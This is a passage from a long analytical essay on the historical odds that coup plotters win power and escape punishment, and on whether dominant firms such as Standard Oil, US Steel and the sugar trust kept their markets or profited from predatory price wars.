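Coup leaders often govern poor or violent countries, where any ruler would be at risk. Zhu used a Cox model to try to separate the effect of the coup from the effect of those conditions. Each time a leader is forced out, the model compares him with all the leaders who had lasted as long and were still in office. A leader who retires, loses an election or dies naturally doesn't count as forced out and is left out of later comparisons.

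The results are hazard ratios, which give one group's risk of losing office at any given moment as a multiple of another's. Zhu's first model used conditions at the time each leader took office, such as the type of regime, national income and the level of political violence. In that model, leaders installed by coups had a 77% higher risk than leaders who had come in by the rules (a hazard ratio of 1.77). A second model updated the conditions every year, and the ratio fell to 1.26, which is not statistically significant. Leaders who extended their terms had ratios of 1.21 and 1.22, neither significant.

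Regime type had a much larger effect. In the second model, leaders of military regimes had 3.17 times the risk of leaders of dominant-party regimes, and leaders of personalist regimes, where one man controls the state, had 1.78 times the risk. Leaders were also safer when the economy was growing, as selectorate theory predicts for rulers with more money to hand out.

Zhu concludes that the way a leader gained power doesn't independently affect how long he lasts, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The estimate of 1.26 for leaders who took power in a coup means a 26% higher risk of being forced out, with a margin of error from about 10% lower to about 75% higher. The estimate for leaders who extended their terms is even less precise, because only 20 of them were forced out.

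Holding regime type constant may also understate the danger of taking power by coup. Coups often create military regimes, so some of the danger that the model attributes to military rule may be a consequence of the coup. An officer considering a coup cares about the whole risk. In Zhu's data, 75 of 152 coup-installed leaders (49%) lost power by force, compared with 195 of 1,506 leaders (13%) who had come to power by the rules.

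### What happens to plotters who fail

John Chin and Joe Wright report in Portside's *Bolsonaro Joins a Rogues' Gallery of Coup Plotters* that most leaders of failed coups survive. Some die in the attempt, as Christian Malanga did in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2024. Others are executed afterwards. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire put more than a dozen junior officers and civilians to death in 1978 over an alleged plot. But many conspirators only lose their posts or go into exile, and Chin and Wright mention an estimate that 40% receive relatively light punishment.

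The 40% estimate is given without a source. *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) reports that slightly over 60% of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 faced prison or execution, and the 40% seems to be the remainder. Both figures probably come from Easton and Siverson (2018), who built a dataset on how severely governments punish failed coups for *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*. If so, the two figures are a single piece of evidence. The remainder could also include people who spent years in exile as well as people who were merely demoted.

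The figure covers conspirators in general, and a ringleader can probably expect worse than a lieutenant who followed orders. De Bruin and Sullivan describe research on failed plots in seven African countries between 1957 and 1994, which found that rulers tended to put plotters from their own coalition on trial and to punish political opponents outside the courts. Chin and Wright say that punishment outside the courts is often harsher. So insiders may have less to lose if they fail, and they are also much more likely to succeed.

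Presidents who fail at a self-coup in a democracy are most often impeached and removed, according to Chin and Wright, but they can also go to prison. Pedro Castillo of Peru lost office in 2022 and was sentenced to more than 11 years in November 2025. Yoon lost office in South Korea in 2025 and was sentenced to life in prison in February 2026. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil plotted to stay in power after losing the 2022 election, but the commanders of the army and air force refused to take part, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The generals who ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985, after a successful coup, were never punished.

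In Chin and Wright's data, only one leader has failed at a self-coup and kept his office. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador brought armed soldiers into the legislature in February 2020, during a dispute with the opposition, and then backed down. He suffered no consequences, won a supermajority the following year and has since abolished presidential term limits.

A failed plotter can also win power later, as Rawlings did. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in an election six years later. But Chin and Wright say only a few failed coup leaders have gone on to win power.

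A failed coup often strengthens the ruler it was meant to remove. He learns who is disloyal and gains an excuse to dismiss people he already distrusted. Autocrats purge more of their ministers, especially senior ones, after failed coups, and some take over powers they used to share. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a referendum the next year replaced the parliamentary system with a much stronger presidency.

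Easton and Siverson found that authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges after a failed coup stayed in office longer, while purges did not help democratic leaders stay longer. The purges may not fully explain the difference, since a ruler has to be fairly strong to carry out a harsh one. Still, plotters who want to end a dictatorship, and not just take it over, should consider that a failed coup could leave the dictator stronger.

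### From an attempt to a safe retirement

Combining the figures on success, exits and punishment gives a rough estimate of how often a coup attempt leads to power and then to a safe departure. If half of 200 attempts succeed, there are 100 new rulers. If they are like other leaders who took office irregularly, about 51 would also lose it irregularly and 49 would not. At Goemans's rates, 20% of the 51 and 92% of the 49 would escape punishment, or about 55 people. For the 100 failed attempts, the estimate that De Bruin and Sullivan report implies about 60 cases of prison or execution.

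| Outcome | Out of 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Wins power and is unpunished a year after leaving it | 55 |
| Wins power and later goes into exile | 23 |
| Wins power and later faces prison or death | 22 |
| Fails and faces prison or execution | 60 |
| Fails and gets a lighter punishment, or none | 40 |

About 28% of attempts therefore end with someone who has won power and escaped punishment. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

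| Change to the calculation | Share who win and escape punishment |
|---|---|
| No change | 28% |
| Exile doesn't count as punishment | 39% |
| Only death counts as punishment | 45% |
| Two-thirds of winners leave irregularly, as dictators do in Svolik's data | 22% |
| Coup leaders who leave by the rules are safe 70% of the time, not 92% | 22% |
| Plots that somebody foiled count as failures | 23% |
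| The plotters are combat officers | 16% |
| The plotters are elite officers | 42% |

The 92% is the least reliable number in this calculation. It comes from all leaders, most of whom had never seized power, and a general who seized power has probably given more people a reason to prosecute him. The calculation also assumes that everyone who avoided an irregular exit left by the rules, although some died in office of natural causes, which is arguably a better result for a dictator than retirement. The exit rates cover everyone who entered irregularly, including rebels who won civil wars. The one-year cut-off also means that someone like Pinochet, who was arrested years after leaving office, counts as safe.

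The 28% also describes the person who ends up in charge. Most coups have several plotters but produce one ruler, who may later purge the others. A colonel who joins somebody else's coup shares the danger of failing but has a much smaller chance of ruling.

Whether 28% is good enough depends on how much a person values power that ends badly. Suppose that not trying is worth 0, winning and leaving safely is worth 10, prison or death is worth −10, and exile or a lighter punishment is worth 0. Winning is then worth 3.3 on average and failing −6, so an attempt needs about a 65% chance of success to break even. The average attempt has a 50% chance, so under these assumptions it is not worth making.

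But those values leave out the years a ruler enjoyed before his fall. If ruling and then going into exile is worth 5, and ruling and then facing prison or death is worth −5, winning is worth about 5.6. The chance of success needed to break even drops to 52%, so the average attempt roughly breaks even. If elite and combat officers face the same fates after winning and losing, then on either set of values elite officers, who succeed 76% of the time, gain on average from attempting a coup, while combat officers, who succeed 29% of the time, lose.

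A sitting leader who wants to stay past the end of a term has better odds. In Zhu's data, 20 of 58 leaders who extended their terms later lost power by force. If Goemans's rates of punishment apply, about 67% of leaders who extend their terms would escape punishment. Since 77% of attempts succeed, about 52% of leaders who try would both extend their time in office and go unpunished after leaving it.

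That is nearly twice the figure for coups, but a president who leaves on time also has a 92% chance of being safe a year later. If he overstays successfully, he gets about nine more years in power on average, and his chance of a safe exit drops by about 25 percentage points. That may be worth it to a president who expects a trial as soon as he steps down, but it is a great risk for one who could retire in peace.

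## Whether dominant firms stay dominant

Between 1895 and 1904, about 1,800 American manufacturing firms merged into nearly 160 large companies (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). Many of these mergers, which historians call consolidations, joined most of an industry's leading firms at once. In 1899, when the wave peaked, the merging firms' assets equalled 12.5% of the country's annual output, according to Creanza. The wave is the closest thing in business to a long list of coup attempts, because many people tried to take control of their markets within a few years and economists later traced both the failures and the successes.

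Manufacturers merged partly to protect themselves from price wars. Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement* traces the wave to the depression that began in 1893. Manufacturers had recently built expensive factories, and when demand fell they fought severe price wars. They tried to agree on higher prices, but the agreements kept collapsing. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, they merged instead. In terms of the break-even rule, not trying was worth little to a manufacturer who expected more price wars.

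### How many won their markets

Lamoreaux estimates that about half of the consolidations started with more than 40% of their market, including about a third that had more than 70%. Markham (1955), in *Survey of the Evidence and Findings on Mergers*, found that only about one merger in five won 40% or more. The number of winners is similar in both, about 80 of Lamoreaux's 160 consolidations and about 71 of Markham's roughly 340 mergers. Markham's proportion is lower because his list was longer and included many mergers that joined only a small part of an industry.

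Markham doubted that all 340 were attempts at monopoly. Organisers who left out most of an industry's leading firms must have known that they would not control it. The success rate among those who wanted control was therefore probably higher than one in five.

The early market share figures may also be unreliable, because the financial writer John Moody often took them from the promoters who organised the mergers. Moody credited American Hide and Leather with about 55% of the upper leather industry, although it had combined only 22 of the 407 establishments that made upper leather. Markham removed 19 mergers from Moody's list of large winners for reasons like this.

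### How the mergers turned out

Livermore (1935), in *The Success of Industrial Mergers*, studied how well the mergers did as businesses. These are his results for 328 of them, as Markham reports them.

| Outcome | Mergers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 146 | 45% |
| Limping success, after a minor reorganisation | 28 | 9% |
| Rejuvenation, after the original owners lost much of their stake | 13 | 4% |
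| Failure | 141 | 43% |

Livermore wanted to correct the impression that the trusts, as people called the big new companies, had turned out badly. He said more than half had succeeded, which is right if the limping companies count as successes. Markham counted the rejuvenations as failures, which gives a failure rate of 47%. He thought this was high for companies formed from firms that had already survived their risky early years. Of the failures, 53 came soon after the merger.

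An earlier study by Arthur Dewing was much gloomier and judged only one large merger in seven a success. But Dewing looked at just 35 mergers and compared their profits with forecasts and with earlier profits that the organisers had probably inflated. Six of the mergers he did not count as successes had earned only a little less than expected.

Livermore credited 130 of the 146 successes to better technology and management, strong brands, new products or the commercial use of research. He attributed only 16 to monopoly or to "unfair and vexatious practices". Even if all 16 were among the 71 mergers that won a large share, fewer than a quarter of those 71 owed their lasting success to market power. His attributions are a matter of judgment, though, since a firm with monopoly profits can more easily afford good managers and laboratories.

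A monopolist's high prices can attract the competitors that end its control of a market. In the earlier example, a monopolist charges 60 for a product that costs 20 to make, so a newcomer with costs as high as 50 can undercut it and still make money. According to Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904*, most consolidations were actually less efficient than the rivals that appeared almost immediately. When the consolidations raised prices, new firms entered, and the consolidations quickly lost market share unless they could keep competitors out.

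### Standard Oil, US Steel and other trusts

Standard Oil grew faster than any of the later consolidations. Its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s, helped by secret discounts from railways. As rivals grew up around new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere, its share of refining fell to probably about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. Standard Oil therefore controlled most of its market for more than thirty years.

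US Steel, which the banker J. P. Morgan put together in 1901, began with two-thirds of the American steel market. By the 1930s it had one-third, according to *Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt, 1989). Later steel mergers elsewhere also lost market share, as did the typical American trust.

| Firm and market | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, American refining | 90% around 1880 | About two-thirds in 1911 |
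| US Steel, American steel | 67% in 1901 | 33% by the 1930s |
| British Steel, British steel | 70% in 1967 | 48% in 1980, 59% in 1983 |
| Nippon Steel, Japanese raw steel | 36% in 1967 | 28% in 1984 |
| Average of 34 American trusts | 69% in 1905 | 45% in 1929 |

The decline in the last row, which comes from work by the economists Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, amounts to about one percentage point a year. This figure probably understates how quickly dominance faded after the merger wave, because the sample could not include consolidations that collapsed before 1905.

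A few trusts did much better than average. General Electric, National Biscuit and International Harvester all came out of the merger wave and, according to McCraw and Reinhardt, dominated their industries for generations.

### Why owners may choose to lose market share

A shrinking market share isn't necessarily bad for a firm's owners. Suppose the monopolist in the earlier example can make its product for 20, while newcomers can't make it for less than 30. If it charges just under 30, nobody enters, and it earns about 700 a year indefinitely. If it charges 60, it earns 1,600 in the first year, but newcomers then take part of its profit every year.

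With an interest rate of 10%, a steady 700 a year is worth 7,000 today (700 / 0.10). If the 1,600 shrinks each year by a fraction d, the stream is worth 1,600 / (0.10 + d).

| Profit lost to newcomers each year | Value of charging 60 | Value of charging just under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,667 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| 20% | 5,333 | 7,000 |

The owners make more money with the high price, even though the firm loses market share, as long as newcomers take less than about 13% of the remaining profit each year. In the full theory, called dynamic limit pricing, the firm can adjust its price as rivals grow, but the reasoning is the same.

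*The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) tested the theory that dominant firms give up market share gradually to maximise their owners' wealth. The profits and market shares of 42 American manufacturers that had once been dominant mostly fit the theory. Firms in industries that were hard to enter kept higher profits, lost share more slowly, or both.

But a firm can behave as the theory predicts without having made the calculation. McCraw and Reinhardt argue that US Steel lost ground partly because its chairman, Elbert Gary, wanted stable prices and feared an antitrust case, and partly because it was badly organised. In 1911 Gary told government investigators that the heads of his own subsidiaries had complained about his steady prices, which they thought were building up competitors who often charged less. He also said that US Steel's share of some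 products, such as wire and tin plate, was too large and that he was content to let it fall.

Gary could give up half of his market over thirty years and still run one of the largest companies in the world, but a dictator who lets rivals grow that strong may be killed.

### High profits fade more than they disappear

Market share is only a rough guide to profit, so other economists have followed profits directly. In the best-known work, Dennis Mueller tracked several hundred large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. He asked how much of a firm's above-average profit carries over from one year to the next, and whether some of it ever goes away.

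Suppose a firm's return on its assets starts 10 percentage points above average, that half of each year's excess survives into the next, and that the firm also has some lasting advantage that adds 1 point a year. Its excess return is then

next year's excess = 1 + 0.5 × this year's excess.

In this invented example, the firm's excess profit falls from 10 points to 6, then 4, then 3, and gradually approaches 2. Competition removes most of the excess within three or four years, but the last 2 points remain for as long as the firm keeps its advantage. Mueller found a similar pattern in real firms. High profits moved towards the average, but the firms that started with the highest profits tended to stay somewhat above it. Later studies in other countries found broadly the same thing.

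Schumpeter's followers can point to the share of high profits that fades, and Thiel's to the share that persists. Mueller could only follow firms that survived, which probably makes high profits look more durable than they were. Persistent profits also don't show that a firm bullied anyone, since it may just be more efficient than its rivals, as Demsetz argued.

### Concentration can rise while leaders fall

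Big firms' share of the American economy has grown for a century, which seems hard to reconcile with the decline of the trusts. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) estimates from tax statistics that the top 1% of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97% between the early 1930s and 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1% also increased their share of sales by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018. Concentration rose more in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and more in services, retail and wholesale after that.

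Other rich countries show the same trend. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) added ten countries to the American data. In the six countries with long records of sales, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% in the 2010s. Their share of employment stayed at roughly half, perhaps because large firms expanded more by buying machines than by hiring.

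These figures describe whichever firms are largest at the time. Imagine an economy of 300 firms, so that the top 1% is three firms.

| Firm | Share of sales in the 1950s | Share of sales in the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | Closed |
| B | 15% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 15% |
| D | 1% | 40% |
| E | Not yet founded | 25% |
| The other 296 firms | 49% | 18% |

The three largest firms had 50% of sales in the 1950s (A, B and C) and 80% in the 2010s (D, E and C). Concentration rose, but the largest firm of the 1950s went out of business and the second largest lost most of its sales. The combined share of A, B and C fell to 17%.

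Real lists of large firms also show heavy turnover. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares *Fortune* magazine's rankings of large American companies in 1955 and 2018. Of the 388 largest industrial companies in 1955, 21% were still on the list in 2018. Companies on the 2018 list had absorbed another 21%, directly or through later deals, and foreign firms had bought 22%. The remaining 36% had dropped out in other ways. In retail and wholesale, nine of the 50 largest companies remained in the top 50.

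Many of today's largest industrial firms are very old, but many of them were not among the largest in the mid-twentieth century. In 2018, the median age of the 388 largest was 98, and 137 of them were founded between 1880 and 1920. Only 50 of those 137 were among the 388 largest in 1955. Others, such as Xerox and Harley-Davidson, reached the top group later. Ma and colleagues think that firms from those decades had an advantage because they adopted mass production early and kept learning from experience. This helped the generation as a whole, even though the leading firms kept changing.

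A firm can be in the top 1% without dominating a market, because the United States has millions of corporations and its top 1% includes tens of thousands of them. *Some Facts about Dominant Firms*, by the economists Gutiérrez and Philippon, covered a much smaller group at the very top and found that dominant American firms had not become larger since 1960. When a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one shop, national concentration rises, but local shoppers gain a choice.

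Kwon and colleagues also found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales in the century of American tax data. The share fell in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined slowly until the 1980s and then rose slightly. If rising concentration had given firms more and more power over prices, we might expect the share to have grown.

### Whether leaders have become harder to displace

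Recent leaders may be safer than the trusts were. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) estimated the risk that one of the four largest firms in an American industry, by sales, would no longer be in the top four after four years. That risk rose for several decades after 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000.

The rise before 2000 fits an older finding. *Myth of critical mass* (Kay and Hannah, 1998) reports that in about 50 industries in the 1980s, the largest firm lost around 5% of its market share on average.

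Bessen and colleagues think that software explains most of the fall since 2000 in how often leading firms are displaced. Leading firms began to invest far more than their rivals in software for their own use, such as Walmart's and Amazon's systems for managing stock. Over the same period, the gap between the leaders and their nearest rivals hardly changed in acquisitions, lobbying, or research and development spending. If this is right, recent leaders have kept their positions mainly by becoming better at running complicated businesses. Their methods are hard to copy, though, so the result may still be bad for competitors and perhaps for customers.

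The European evidence is mixed. The European Commission's *Protecting competition in a changing world* (2024) found that leading firms' market shares had become more stable over the previous 25 years, and that profits had risen at the top. *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets* (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) also found less movement among leaders between 2012 and 2021. But *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, which covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, found that leaders' positions were about as open to challenge as before, with only some signs of decline. That study took more care than usual to define industries narrowly, account for the geographic reach of competition and treat firms with the same owner as one.

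Studies of brands seem to point the other way. ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership* reports that half of leading brands lose the lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the product and the period, and that leads have been shorter in recent eras. A brand that loses the lead very rarely regains it. However, the underlying study, *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (2013), is too old to cover most of the period in which Bessen and colleagues think leaders became safer. A company can also replace its own leading brand or buy the one that overtakes it. Calligaris and colleagues found that new and acquired brands account for a large part of big companies' growth, so brands could turn over faster while the companies that own them keep their lead.

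Some leaders in new industries still fall quickly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that AI models usually stay among the best for their price for only a few months. A company whose model falls behind may not lose its customers as quickly, but the report says that data on market shares in AI are hard to get.

On balance, the evidence that leading firms have become harder to displace since 2000 is fairly strong for the United States and weaker for Europe. But twenty-five years is a short time to judge dominance. Someone who had watched Standard Oil for the twenty-five years before 1900 would also have had good reason to think its position was permanent.

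How long a leader stays on top also varies by industry. A leader can last a long time by chance, especially if it starts far ahead. To account for this, Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, compared 45 Japanese industries over 23 years with a model of random changes in market share. In at least some of the industries, leaders lasted longer than the model predicted. Faccio and McConnell found that large firms were more likely to stay large if they started out especially large or had political connections. Connections helped most where regulations kept new firms out.

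### Market share, money and survival

Whether dominance pays depends on which payoff matters. Dominant firms kept their market share for longer than the second view predicts. At a loss of one percentage point a year, the average trust that had 69% of its market in 1905 would still have had 59% after ten years and 49% after twenty. That is close to the first view's prediction that a dominant firm will keep most of its market for a decade or two. But this result applies only to firms that had already won dominance and lasted until 1905. The second view fits better when all the firms that sought dominance are counted, since most mergers never won a large share and many of those that did soon lost it. The influence of entry barriers and political connections supports the third view.

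The people who sold early often did well even when the new company did badly. Suppose that a promoter buys ten mills worth $1 million each, pays $1.2 million for each of them, and sells shares in the combined company for $15 million. In the eighteen months before October 1903, the shares of 100 leading industrial companies lost 43.4% of their value. If the new company's shares fell by as much, the results would be:

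| | Gave up | Ended with | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owners, paid in cash | $10 million | $12 million | +$2 million |
| Promoter, before expenses | $12 million | $15 million | +$3 million |
| Investors who bought the shares | $15 million | $8.5 million | −$6.5 million |

A mill owner who had accepted $1.2 million in shares instead of cash would have been left with about $680,000, though his mill might also have lost value in the crash. Andrew Carnegie, the largest owner to sell to US Steel, took his payment in bonds, so his fortune did not depend on how much of the market the new company kept.

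Markham thought that many mergers were mainly a way to sell shares at high prices. He lists ten early failures that outside promoters had organised or that had earned their promoters large profits. By contrast, seven of eleven mergers in which outside promoters played little part succeeded. This is a small and possibly unrepresentative group, but it fits his explanation. Consistent with the first view, the attempt to dominate a market paid for the sellers, but they made their money by selling control to investors who overvalued it.

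Survival is the easiest of the three to achieve. Counting the limping successes, 53% of the mergers in Livermore's study survived without ruining their original owners, far more than dominated a market for long. US Steel was still on the *Fortune* list in 2018, long after it had lost most of its original market share. Since Livermore traced most of the clear successes to good management and products, survival supports the third view more than it supports the idea that dominance itself pays. Survival also matters less to a shareholder than to a manager, because a shareholder can move his money to another company, while a manager loses his job if the company closes.

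## Whether aggressive business methods pay

A firm can win a market by making a better product, by buying its competitors or by attacking them. Economists have studied predation more than any other form of attack. A predatory firm takes losses, usually by cutting prices, to drive out, deter or cheaply buy a rival. It gives up money now in the hope of making more later, so to tell whether predation paid, we need to know both how much the firm lost and how much it later gained. Economists have managed to estimate both for very few firms.

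### The argument over Standard Oil

For most of the twentieth century, people thought Standard Oil had shown that predatory pricing works. The journalist Ida Tarbell reported in 1904 that the company sold oil at a loss where it had competitors and charged high prices where it had none. The government later accused it of doing this in more than a hundred local markets, and in 1911 the Supreme Court agreed that it had cut prices to suppress competition.

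McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that cutting prices to ruin rivals would have been foolish. Suppose a firm with 75% of sales and the same costs as its rivals cuts its price below cost. It loses three times as much as all of them combined. The rivals can also close for a while and let it serve every customer at a loss. If they go bankrupt, somebody can buy their plants and reopen them once prices rise. McGee thought it would be cheaper and quicker to buy the rivals at the start.

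In the earlier example, two equal firms earn 711 a year each and a monopolist earns 1,600. One firm could buy the other for the equivalent of 711 a year and keep 889. If it instead cuts its price to 10, half of what the product costs to make, and its rival shuts down for the year, it has to supply 90 units at a loss of 10 each. The year-long price war costs it 1,789, which is the 900 it loses plus the 889 it would have earned by buying the rival at once.

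The price war makes sense only if the rival then sells for much less. If the rival accepts 300 a year instead of 711, the attacker saves 411 a year, a return of 23% on the cost of the war. If the rival holds out for 650, the return is about 3%. McGee expected rivals to hold out, because they would know that such low prices couldn't last.

He also read the trial record, which has more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. Standard had bought 123 refineries, and he found no case in which it had used predatory price cuts to force a refiner to sell or close. Among the businesses that sold oil to shops and households, he found fewer than ten whose sale or disappearance seemed connected to price cuts. Several former employees who testified about Standard's ruthless methods had gone on to compete with it and prospered.

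Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, replied that McGee had claimed far more than the record could support. Proving that Standard never sold below cost would have required comparing its prices with its costs, which McGee did not do. When a former employee described a price war and a current employee denied it, McGee treated the charge as unproven and then concluded that the price war had not happened.

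There is also direct evidence that Standard sold below cost. According to a government report of 1907, its St Louis affiliate attacked some new competitors in 1896 and went from a profit of 2.4 cents a gallon to a loss of 1.3 cents. Dalton and Esposito re-examined the trial record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (2007). Leslie reports that they found several cases of prices below variable cost, which is the cost a firm saves by producing less. Leslie admits that their general definition of predation is too broad, because it would include an efficient firm that undercuts its rivals without ever selling at a loss.

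Standard fought a price war in Boston with a refiner called Cornplanter, which survived and agreed to divide the market. McGee took this as evidence against predation. But within days of the agreement the price of oil rose from 6.5 to 10 cents, and Dalton and Esposito say that Cornplanter had given up 80% of its sales in the area. A price war can be profitable even if the rival survives, provided that the rival stops competing.

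Leslie makes a good case that Standard sometimes sold at a loss to hurt competitors, but that doesn't show it made money by doing so, since neither side calculated the return. Wright (2013), in *What Would Predatory Pricing Law be without John McGee?*, disputes Leslie's further claim that McGee's article distorted American law, but sets aside the disagreement over the evidence.

Price wars probably don't explain how Standard became dominant. Most of the disputed episodes date from the 1890s and 1900s, when it had already controlled most American refining for years. Lamoreaux traces its rise to a scheme of the early 1870s called the South Improvement Company. The railways planned to give a few chosen refiners a discount on their own shipments and a payment for every barrel their competitors shipped. Oil producers protested violently and the plan collapsed within months. But by then John D.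 Rockefeller, Standard's president, had used the threat of it to buy out the other refiners in Cleveland, many of whom thought the price was too low.

So McGee was right that Standard grew by buying its rivals, but it also threatened them, whereas his theory suggests it simply offered them a share of the monopoly profits. The threat cost Standard very little because the railways would have paid for the discounts.

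### What price wars earned in tobacco and sugar

McGee suggested that anyone who doubted his logic should look at the prices that alleged predators paid for their rivals. The economist Malcolm Burns did this for American Tobacco in *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors* (1986), which studied the company's purchases of 43 rivals between 1891 and 1906. American Tobacco used profits from cigarettes to move into other tobacco products, and its fight for chewing tobacco in the mid-1890s became known as the "plug war". Price wars significantly reduced what it paid for the firms it had attacked. They also reduced what it paid for firms that sold out peacefully, presumably because the owners had seen what happened to others.

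Burns did not subtract the cost of the price wars. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) does so for the sugar trust, which combined 18 firms and controlled 80% of American refining capacity when it formed in 1887. Sugar suits such a study because every refiner used much the same process and sold an identical product. To make 100 pounds of refined sugar, a refiner needed about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and spent roughly 26 cents on everything else, so a historian can use the price of raw sugar to tell when refined sugar sold below cost.

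The price of refined sugar fell to cost or below in two price wars of about two years each. The second began in 1898, when the coffee company Arbuckle Brothers and Claus Doscher each opened a large refinery. Genesove and Mullin estimate that this war cost the sugar trust $21.13 million in lost profits. It ended in 1900, when Doscher and two smaller refiners agreed to merge into a new company controlled by the trust's president, in return for shares paying about $424,000 a year.

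How good a bargain this was for the trust depends on what the three refiners could have earned without the war. They would have made about $4.5 million a year if prices had stayed as high as in the mid-1890s, or about $1.36 million with much tougher competition. The war may also have discouraged new refineries, or given the trust a larger share of later sales at Arbuckle's expense.

| What the second war may have gained | Yearly return on its cost |
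|---|---|
| Cheaper purchases, if prices would have stayed high | 19.3% |
| Cheaper purchases, if competition would have been tough | 4.4% |
| Fewer new refineries, if the merged refiners did not compete with the trust | 6.6% to 14.8% |
| Fewer new refineries, if they did | At most 3.2% |
| Larger share of later sales | At most 3.7% |

Genesove and Mullin conclude that the war was profitable because the trust could make several of these gains at once. But the calculation assumes the gains last forever, and an antitrust case led the trust to give up control of the merged company after about eleven years. If the gain from cheaper purchases ended then, the 19.3% falls to about 15%. At the low estimate, the trust would have recovered only about half of what the war cost, unless the other gains made up the difference.

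The first war, against a refinery that Claus Spreckels had built in Philadelphia, shows how a predator can lower the price of buying a rival. In 1891 the trust's president secretly bought 45% of Spreckels's plant. The trust later resumed the price war while three other Philadelphia refiners still believed that Spreckels was fighting the trust. They sold for shares worth $10.81 million, and some of them learned of the secret stake only in 1912. Including the $12.16 million that the war cost, the trust spent about $23 million on plants that could be expected to earn $4.45 million a year in peacetime. Genesove and Mullin put the return at 19.5%.

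Most of the newcomers made money despite the attacks. Spreckels earned about 18% a year on his investment, Arbuckle about 12%, and one of the smaller refiners that sold out in 1900 more than 28%, because it had almost five years of high prices first. Only Doscher lost money. He spent $4 million on his refinery, including working capital, and sold it for $2.24 million. With returns like these, people kept building refineries, and the trust's share of sales fell from 91% in 1892 to 43% in 1914.

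So the trust's price wars were probably reasonable investments, though they did not secure its control of the market. They are better evidence for the first view than anything in the Standard Oil record. But the trust started with most of the industry's capacity and a lot of money, so we can't infer much from its success about whether a smaller firm should start a price war.

### When one fight frightens other rivals

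A price war that loses money in one place can still pay if rivals elsewhere hear about it and stay away. Suppose a chain owns the only shop in each of ten towns. Keeping a newcomer out of one town is worth 60 a year for five years, or 300, but a price war there costs 400, so the chain loses 100. If the price war also deters two people from opening shops in other towns, the chain saves another 600 and ends up 500 ahead.

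The economist Reinhard Selten noticed a problem with this reasoning in 1978. When a newcomer arrives in the tenth and last town, there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain does better by sharing the market. The newcomer in the ninth town can work this out, so it knows that a fight there would frighten nobody either. The same argument applies to the eighth town, and so on back to the first. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows everything, the chain should never fight.

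In the early 1980s other economists showed that a little uncertainty can change the result. A newcomer can't be sure the chain would lose money by fighting, because the chain may have lower costs than anyone realises. A chain with ordinary costs can then gain by fighting the first few newcomers, so that later ones take it for a chain that likes to fight. The same doubt may have helped the sugar trust. Genesove and Mullin argue that most of the gains from its price wars, taken one at a time, were too small to justify a war, but large enough that a rival couldn't rule one out.

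In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan think a reputation works best when the attacker also has a real advantage, such as more cash. Many new firms depend on banks that lend more only if early results are good. A price war hurts those results, and the banks can't easily tell whether the war or bad management is to blame. This answers the claim, used to defend McGee's view, that lenders will always rescue an efficient firm from a price war.

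### Attackers choose weak targets

British shipping companies once fought newcomers openly, because the law allowed it. The companies on each route formed a cartel, a group of competitors who agree on prices or divide up the market. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) covers 47 cases between 1879 and 1929 in which a new line tried to enter a cartel's route. Cartels fought price wars in 14 of them. A typical war lasted about three months and cut rates by half. In letters about one newcomer, Frank Strick, cartel members discussed "punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates".

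The cartels mostly attacked weak newcomers. They were more likely to attack lines less than five years old, which tended to have less cash and fewer regular customers, and they let some stronger newcomers join unopposed. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that cartels were also 40% less likely to attack newcomers whose owners had high social status.

Scott Morton found no sign that the time since the last war affected the chance of another. That counts against reputation as the main motive, because a cartel that wanted to look tough should have fought again once memories had faded. She had no detailed figures on costs, so she couldn't calculate what the wars earned.

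Weiman and Levin, in *Preying for Monopoly?* (1994), studied how Southern Bell, the regional telephone company of the American South, responded to the independent companies that sprang up after Bell's main patents expired. Southern Bell charged less than its costs where independents competed with it or threatened to, and earned far less per telephone in those places. Scott Morton reports that by 1913 it had driven out or merged with most of the independents. Telephones may be a special case, though, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, so low prices could win customers whom a rival would struggle to get back.

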